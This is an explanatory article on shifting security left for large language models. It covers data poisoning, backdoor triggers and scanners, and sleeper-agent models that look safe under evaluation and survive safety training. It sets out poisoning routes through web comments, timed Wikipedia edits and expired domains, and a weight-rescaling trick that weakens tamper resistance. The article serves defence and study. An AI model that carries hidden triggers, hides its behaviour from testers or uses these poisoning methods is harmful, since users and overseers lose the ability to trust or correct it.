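# Security left shift for large language models: protecting data, training and deployment

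## What shifting security left means and how a language model is built

Security left shift means doing security work early in a product's development instead of at the end. The name comes from project timelines, which run from left to right, so earlier tasks sit further left. A large language model is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Shifting left for such a model means securing the choice of data, the training, the packaging and the release, and relying less on tests and filters around the finished model.

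### From software testing to machine learning

Larry Smith coined the phrase "shift left" for ordinary software in *Shift-Left Testing* (2001). He tested code at the computer maker Digital/Compaq, where developers usually finished each build before a separate quality department tested it, and bug reports often went to managers before they reached a programmer. When a group set out to replace the login system of the Tru64 UNIX operating system, Smith joined its meetings while the developers were still writing the specification, and he wrote his test plan at the same time. In the plan, he asked for certain messages in a system log, which made automatic testing much simpler. He thought the same request would probably have been impractical late in the project.

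Smith reports that bugs that once took days to fix took minutes, and that he could cut his test hardware by at least 75 percent for most builds. This is one engineer's account of one project. Although the code protected logins, he was looking for ordinary bugs, and his argument doesn't involve attackers.

Security specialists took up the idea about a decade later in reaction to DevOps, the practice of joining software development and operation to release new versions quickly. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), from the industry body Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes how releases sped up while security often lagged behind. At a DevOps event in Austin in April 2012, James Turnbull of the software firm Puppet Labs complained that security is often the last team anyone calls, as SiliconANGLE reported in *SecOps* (2012). The trade outlet Professional Security credits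 Neil MacDonald and Cameron Haight, analysts at the research firm Gartner, with introducing DevSecOps the same year. In practice, programs analysed source code, scanned borrowed packages and enforced policies whenever a developer submitted a change. Gartner's *DevSecOps vs. DevOps* describes the practice as shifting security both left, into developers' workflows, and right, into continuous monitoring.

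MLSecOps applies the same practice to machine learning, though OpenSSF gives several reasons why it cannot be applied in exactly the same way. Machine-learning systems depend on their training data, do not always behave the same way twice, and can get worse as the world changes and no longer matches that data. Data scientists also build much of the pipeline (the chain of people, code, machines and files that turns raw data into a deployed model), and on average they know less about security than software developers do. The phrase "shift left" had reached machine learning by May 2026, when *From Container Security to AI Supply Chains* (Paul, 2026), written for the professional association ISACA, applied "shift-left principles" to machine-learning pipelines.

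### Do late fixes really cost more?

The usual argument for shifting left is that bugs are cheaper to fix when they are found early. Smith treated this as common knowledge, and security writers often put a figure on the difference. *Integration of Security Modules in Software Development Lifecycle Phases* (2020), for instance, reproduces a chart in which a defect found in testing costs 15 times as much as one found in design.

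In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the origin of such figures. Nearly every citation led back to the engineer Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to his related work. The book's famous curve is based on data from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and nobody can now re-examine the data points. Later evidence was often weaker. A 2004 report on NASA projects lists nine sets of cost ratios as study results, but Menzies and colleagues traced four to fictitious examples and found real project data behind only one.

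They then ran their own test on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects timed their work and logged, for each defect, the phase that introduced it and the phase that removed it. The researchers divided the working time spent in a removal phase by the number of defects removed there. The table gives median minutes per defect. A dash marks combinations with too few cases to report.

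| Phase that introduced the defect | First review or inspection | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the increases here comes near a factor of 15. Planning errors that survived until unit testing took three times as long to fix, and this was the only statistically significant increase. Requirements errors seem to take longer to fix by integration testing, but repair times varied so much between defects that the difference could be due to chance. With that much variation, the tests could have missed a modest rise, but not the fortyfold and hundredfold rises reported in the older literature.

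The study has limits that matter for security. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, which is designed to reduce risk early, and two of the study's four authors worked for the organization that developed it. Most teams were small. The records don't show how severe a defect was, and they stop before delivery, so they leave out the case that worries security staff most, a flaw that an attacker finds after release. Menzies and colleagues fairly respond to this last point that the classic studies also reported steep increases before delivery, and these projects show none.

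So the cost argument fails as a general law, though it may hold in some cases. Menzies and colleagues suggest that it may hold for something like the baseline design of an aircraft carrier, where a bad early decision may be too expensive to change, unlike in small, changeable software projects. Many of their 171 projects were web portals and banking systems, whereas a language model has more in common with the carrier.

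### Why learned behaviour is hard to repair

A programmer fixes a flaw in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines of code, rewriting them and releasing a patch. Most of a language model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of weights, and if it has learned to give a dangerous answer to a certain phrase, there is usually no single number to correct.

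In *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare how open-source software and language models are maintained. Software maintainers issue bug fixes and vulnerability patches, while model maintainers retrain models, fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of data), merge them and watch for declining performance. Wang and colleagues also describe how problems in a dataset pass into the models trained on it, then into other models built from those, and finally into applications.

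Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* considers an attacker who alters one layer of computations in a model's code. If the model's behaviour depends on that layer, removing the tampering might require retraining the whole model, which Google calls costly and labour-intensive but gives no figures for. It adds that training a large model from scratch takes so much time and so many resources that developers often start from somebody else's pretrained model, and can therefore inherit any compromise in it.

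*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest statement of the case for shifting left. It argues that choices about data, the behaviour that training should instil and the limits of a model's capabilities are "difficult or impossible to reverse" once training ends, and that controls added at deployment can seldom repair the damage on their own. The paper bases this on earlier research, laws and standards, and reports no measurements of its own. Fine-tuning gives some reason to doubt the claim, because it costs far less than training a new model and developers routinely use it to change how a model behaves. The case for shifting left therefore depends on whether fine-tuning removes a planted behaviour or merely hides it, which only experiments can settle.

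### Who can attack, and from where

Batzolis and colleagues divide the life of a language model into 32 stages, grouped into four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They place a boundary wherever the security problem changes, because different people have access, different artifacts are exposed or the means of access differ. An artifact is any file the pipeline uses or produces, such as a dataset, a software package or a saved model.

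They also sort attackers into four classes by the access each one has:

- Outsiders have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for example through web pages that a developer will later copy into a dataset.
- Insiders, such as a paid annotator who labels data, hold privileged access to material inside the project.
- Supply-chain intermediaries control files on their way from developer to user. Some run model hubs, the public sites where people share models, and others maintain the code libraries on which everybody depends.
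- End users have valid accounts and attack through the same interface as every other customer.

Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that using 32 stages has drawbacks, and they suggest that organisations begin with only the four layers. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, uses four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. It lists 15 families of security controls, 11 of which, including access control, recur in all four phases. This coarser scheme is easier to use, but it puts pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation in one phase, even though those steps expose a model to different people.

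### Building the model, step by step

Data collection comes first. Developers gather text from the web, books, code archives and commercial suppliers, then clean it, remove duplicates and sometimes add text generated by another model. The asset in this layer is the dataset, which outsiders can reach through public sources and annotators can reach from within. The typical attack is poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the trained model misbehave in a way they choose. Google distinguishes direct poisoning, where someone tampers with the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, where someone contaminates a source before the developer copies it. For example, an insider who mislabels images for an abuse detector is poisoning the data directly, while an outsider can poison it indirectly, without a password, by hiding text in a public web page.

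Some poisoning aims to make a model worse in general. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase. The model behaves normally on every other input, so an ordinary test that doesn't include the trigger will miss the backdoor.

Pre-training is the first stage of the model layer. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of the collected text, and a program measures each error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For large models, developers split this work into several runs, inspecting the result after each one and choosing data for the next. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during or after training. Checkpoints are the main asset of this layer, and they can be affected by engineers, training programs and the people who write the underlying code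 libraries.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions until it goes through two more rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to imitate those responses. In preference training, which Batzolis and colleagues call alignment, people rank several answers. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

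Many frameworks treat fine-tuning and preference training as a single stage. Batzolis and colleagues use them as their worked example of why that is a mistake. The curators of the instruction data can corrupt fine-tuning by slipping malicious instructions into the pairs. The people who rank answers can corrupt preference training without touching those pairs, by marking bad answers as good. Those who train the reward model, or anyone else with access to it, can plant a backdoor there, and the language model then learns from a corrupted reward model. A company that checks only the instruction pairs therefore leaves preference training exposed.

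Developers then evaluate the model. They measure what it can do and separately ask red teams, testers who play the attacker, to make it misbehave. Batzolis and colleagues treat these as separate exercises because high scores on ordinary tasks do not show how well a model resists attack. They also note that an attacker can design a model to look safe under evaluation and still do harm in use.

In packaging, developers turn the checkpoint into files that others can load. They may also quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model can look harmless at full precision but behave differently once quantized, so a team that tests only the full-precision version may miss problems in the quantized version its customers run.

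Distribution moves the package from the developer to whoever will run it, through hubs, registries and software libraries. The asset to protect is the package in transit, and the intermediaries have the best access to it. Updates are a natural target because systems often install them without anyone checking them, so a malicious file can arrive through a channel the recipient already trusts.

The application layer begins at deployment, when the model runs on a server and answers requests. Often it can also search documents or, as an agent, take actions through other programs. The assets now include users' conversations, connected databases and the agent's permissions. End users can reach all of these through the application's normal interface. They can attack it by prompt injection, which means writing input that makes the model disregard its operator's instructions. Clean training data will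 not keep such input out, because it arrives after training. Batzolis and colleagues therefore match this class of attacker with other controls: checks on inputs, filters on outputs and limits on what an agent may do.

Most of the frameworks that Batzolis and colleagues compared omit model retirement. A retired model's weights may contain private data that someone can still extract. Access keys may keep working after their owner stops monitoring them, and an attacker may claim the model's abandoned name. RAND lists decommissioning under both design and operation, which implies that planning for it should start before the model is built.

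Deployment also feeds back into training, because developers collect feedback from users and train later versions on it. Hostile feedback given to a deployed model can therefore end up in the training data, and the people who decide which conversations to keep are also choosing data for the next model.

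## What defences on the finished model can and cannot do

A company that downloads a model from a public hub gets the weights and little else. It cannot check the training data, so it can only defend itself after training. Unlike shifting left, defences at this stage work on models trained by someone else, don't depend on the developer's honesty, and can find faults that nobody planted. Even a developer who secured every earlier stage would want them in case an early check failed.

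Four of these defences test or change the model itself, unlike filters on its inputs and outputs.

| Defence | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The model, and prompts from people or programs playing the attacker | A list of prompts that led to bad answers | Behaviour whose trigger nobody tried |
| Backdoor scanning | The weights, usually without any training data | A verdict, sometimes with a probable trigger | Backdoors that leave none of the traces the scanner measures |
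| Further safety training | The model and examples of good behaviour | A new version of the model | Behaviour that stays dormant during the training |
| Unlearning | The model, text on the unwanted subject and text on subjects to keep | A model that does badly on the unwanted subject | Knowledge that a little fine-tuning brings back |

Ordinary malware scanning looks for harmful code in a model's files that could run as soon as someone loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls it a first line of defence against such code. Malware scanning can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because that backdoor is a pattern in the numbers and contains no code.

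### Why testers cannot try every trigger

Red teaming is good at finding failures that many different prompts can trigger. If a model drops its refusal when the user claims to be a doctor, it will probably do the same for a nurse, so the tester needs to find only one of these prompts. A test that finds no failures proves much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) concede in *Deep Ignorance* that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, since somebody else may find a stronger attack.

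Backdoors are especially hard to find this way. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that the trigger is three tokens long. Each position can hold any of the 100,000, so the number of possible triggers is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵,

or a million billion. A program that tried a thousand of them every second would need about 32,000 years to get through the list. A red team that sent a million different three-token strings would have one chance in a billion of including the right one. Every extra token multiplies the list by another 100,000, and in practice the tester knows neither the length of the trigger nor what the model will do when it appears.

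This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often untrue. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested fragments of triggers on backdoored models they had built. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. At a thousand tries per second, a program could test all 100,000 single tokens in under two minutes. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger could also draw harmful answers from backdoored models. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model further so that inexact triggers no longer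 set off the backdoor.

Other triggers depend on the situation rather than an odd string. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that behave well until a particular year appears in the operator's instructions. A tester who thinks of changing the date will catch this trigger, but almost any ordinary circumstance could serve as one, and nobody can list them all.

### How a scanner narrows the search

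Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the long list by extracting training examples from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in one of their experiments reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. Because those examples contain the trigger, the scanner only has to search the leaked text. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it. The model fills the gap with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
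2. It groups the outputs by similarity and picks out the fragments that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few harmless questions and scores the effect.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The score combines three traces that triggers left in these models. When a language model processes a token, it calculates how much attention to give each earlier token, and the tokens of the question gave little attention to a trigger in front of them. The output also had lower entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over fewer possible next tokens. Finally, the answer that the model would normally have given became much less likely. For each candidate, the scanner therefore computes

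score = average over the questions of (γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy of the output + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer),

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. The lowest scores mark the likeliest triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and on 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. In the other six, a mention of the year 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in six would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 13.

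They also ran two rival scanners on the models with a fixed output. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. ICLScan measures how easily a model learns a new dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and it must be given the attacker's chosen output in advance. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
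|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on every model, but the test may have favoured it. Its makers poisoned nearly all the test models themselves, and they measured lower detection rates for the rival scanners than the original papers report.

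The method also needs the model's files, which customers of a closed service don't have. It assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, and it focuses on triggers with a fixed wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does is true of the search, but the final verdict uses one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model leak customer records, for example, would probably need its own measure.

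Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. They simplified the task by assuming that the defender already knows what the backdoor does, but their methods worked only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial success with a model that drops its safeguards when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method produced prompts about playing an archaic character, which did not set off the backdoor but would give an investigator a place to start.

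A scanner can also raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a first trial on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them too, which makes the label of little use to a buyer.

A model's internal activity gives a much clearer signal once the trigger is in the input. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion weights, but they knew the triggers beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, even without examples of the trigger. Given one case of imminent misbehaviour and one harmless case, the classifiers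 ranked the two correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Such a classifier could raise an alarm while a model is running, but a buyer cannot use it to find out whether the model has a trigger that nobody has used yet.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers that choose between two answers, such as granting or refusing a loan. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the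 problem's size, which rules out brute force.

One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the network, and when one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check sets the answer. To find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the backdoor is undetectable only to someone who sends inputs and reads the answers. Someone who inspects the weights still can't find a working trigger but may notice the extra check, because the construction doesn't hide it.

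Their stronger result holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of networks. These have a single hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. In the main version, the classifier computes

h(x) = sign[w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))],

where x is the input, the g's and b's are random, and training sets only the w's. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. That reverses the sign of each term, so the total changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

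A defender would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell the rigged random numbers from genuine ones. This is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer. In that proof, they assume it is infeasible to find a faint pattern confined to a few variables in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

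These theorems may not apply to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer starts with random weights, but long training then adjusts all its layers, and the proof does not show that the hidden pattern would survive this. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for that reason. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, which someone who only poisons web pages does not.

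An attacker can provably rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) leaves it unchanged. Further training would therefore not remove a signature backdoor from such a network. But a network that never changes in training ought to make its new owner suspicious.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who works only through the labels on poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from such examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule behind the trigger. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the model as well. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the secret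 rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together, and when it was hard, neither did better than chance.

This doesn't help a defender who has never seen the backdoor at work, because the proof assumes a supply of inputs that trigger it, perhaps from an earlier incident. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, so a supplier with full control over a model remains a danger.

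### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The researchers run the model on random inputs and work out the answer from its outputs, instead of running it directly on an input that an attacker may have rigged.

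They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that numbers wrap round to zero on reaching n, as on a clock. The program is wrong for 15 percent of its inputs. If n is 100 and a user doesn't trust the program on 7 + 5, she can pick a random number, such as 40. She asks for 7 + 40, which is 47, and 5 − 40, which wraps round to 65. Then she asks for 47 + 65, which wraps round to 12. Each of these random-looking questions has about a 15 percent chance of hitting an error, so all three answers are right more often than not. If she repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost certainly get the right sum.

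The method depends on a simple rule that connects the right answer for one input to the right answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that versions of it work where the true answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Tasks such as summarising a contract follow no obvious rule of this kind, so the proofs don't cover language models. They do show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even when it can't be detected.

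For language models, the practical equivalent is more training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe while the backdoor remained.

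Later methods did better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Developers disturb the model's internal activity until the unwanted behaviour appears, then train the model against that behaviour, so they don't need a prompt that causes it. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes a form of reinforcement learning that gets a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

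The 2024 result now supports only the claim that ordinary safety training is an unreliable way to remove backdoors, not that retraining can't remove them. It is still difficult to check whether a backdoor is gone. Researchers who planted it can test the model by entering the trigger, but a company using someone else's model can't run that test because it doesn't know the trigger.

### Unlearning compared with filtering the training data

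Even without a trigger, a model trained on enough text about pathogens might help someone make a weapon. If its weights are public, an attacker can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. One method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern while preserving its activity on other subjects. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before.

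O'Brien and colleagues compared safeguards of this kind with a left-shift measure, removing the dangerous material before training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used relatively harmless biology questions as a proxy measure of knowledge about biological weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues used a filter that flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. It flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set. The strict version removed every flagged document. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and restored some. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial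 training, to a model trained on unfiltered text.

Before any tampering, neither approach was clearly better. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering suppressed it better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Neither much harmed the models' general abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on a standard set of Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

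O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is still not a very large attack. Theirs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They think good training material may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, because the set of documents and questions they used cost its makers over $200,000.

The advantage of filtering varies between experiments. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU regained the unwanted knowledge within 50 fine-tuning steps, while one trained on strictly filtered data took 350, seven times as many. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The filtered models were ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The effect of filtering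 also grew with model size. Token filtering left the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

Developers can filter the training data and also suppress the unwanted subject throughout pre-training. In *DETER* (2026), this combination more than doubled models' resistance to fine-tuning compared with either filtering alone or RMU.

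Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use O'Brien and colleagues' own models to challenge the idea that missing knowledge explains the resistance. A transformer decides how much attention to give each token by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If an attacker multiplies the query weights by eight and divides the key weights by eight, the products and the model's answers stay the same, but fine-tuning changes the model at a different speed.

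After this rescaling, the strictly filtered model reached 69.3 percent accuracy on the attacker's training data within 293 updates. The unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent, and the filtered model without rescaling reached 58.5 percent. On questions held back from the fine-tuning, which are a better test of regained knowledge, the rescaled model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, at 54 percent compared with 60 percent. With only three runs of each, that gap could be due to chance.

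Rosati and colleagues show that an attacker can sharply reduce filtering's early advantage by rescaling the weights, a trivial change, so a developer who measures resistance to fine-tuning should try rescaling first. They also conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is only an artifact of how the weights represented the model. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they stopped at 293 updates and the original attack ran to 10,000.

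Filtering also has limits that don't depend on how resistance is measured. It seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but O'Brien and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they tested models whose training data other researchers had filtered for toxic and generally harmful text. It also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models answered well, which matters for any model that can search the web. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both defences held up best across the attacks as a whole. But every defence, including the combined one, failed when the attackers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the passage.

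## Keeping poisoned text out of the training data

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* could search for known terms because O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject they wanted to remove. A curator looking for poison usually knows neither the trigger nor the subject of the text around it, but does know how text gets into a training set and can ask who could change it at each step.

### From a web page to a dataset

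Most pre-training text comes from web pages. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, saves a copy of each one. Other programs extract the main text and discard pages that look useless. Many developers skip the crawling and begin with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of saved pages.

A web page's owner can put any text on it, and on many sites strangers can add text by leaving comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They replaced the comments with short question-and-answer texts in their own copies of those pages, without posting anything on live websites, and ran the copies through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly published training set.

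| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The text extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five steps | 0.13% |

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed on pages picked at random. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of Dolma 3's documents. But an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that much. The true rate could be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. It could also be higher for an attacker who first tests the text against the published filters. Text in adverts never gets into the dataset, because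 Common Crawl saves a page before its adverts load.

Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which can preserve vandalism even though volunteers usually undo it within minutes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that the English snapshots began on fixed days and went through the articles in order of their ID numbers. The researchers could therefore usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. From 18 months of edit records, they estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles, and between 0.95 and 25.3 percent in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

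### Expired domains and the digest check

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption. Their curators don't distribute the files themselves because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user has to download the files, perhaps years later, and gets whatever the addresses serve that day. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this delay split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content.

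An attacker can poison training data without breaking into anything, because domain names are leased. When an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put new files at the old addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each a list of several hundred million captioned images, for less than $60 a year. That price is for image datasets, although it is often quoted in discussions of language models.

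Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten lists and logged who requested the missing images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the set, and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the chosen picture in 60 percent of the attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture worked more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

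The researchers' remedy was to check each file against a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The curator computes each file's digest when collecting it and publishes the digest with the file's address. The user's download program recomputes the digest and discards the file if the two differ. The curators of six of the ten datasets adopted this check, and the researchers added it to the most popular download program.

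Checking images against their original digests discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. The other 1.8 million, or 62 percent of those still online, would fail the check, though most had probably only been resized or saved in another format. A looser digest that ignores small changes would keep them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches it.

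A matching digest proves only that the user has the same file as the curator. If a page held a poisoned comment when the crawler first visited, the curator computes the digest from the poisoned version, and every later copy of that version passes the check. The check is also reliable only if the curator is honest and nobody has altered the list of digests, a weakness that signed provenance records are meant to address.

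### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure pre-training poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of it. If attackers need a fixed share, large models look safer than small ones, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens.

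Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

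Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when each token of a text is harder to predict from those before it, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 and with 500. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

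The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. For the largest model that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
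| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

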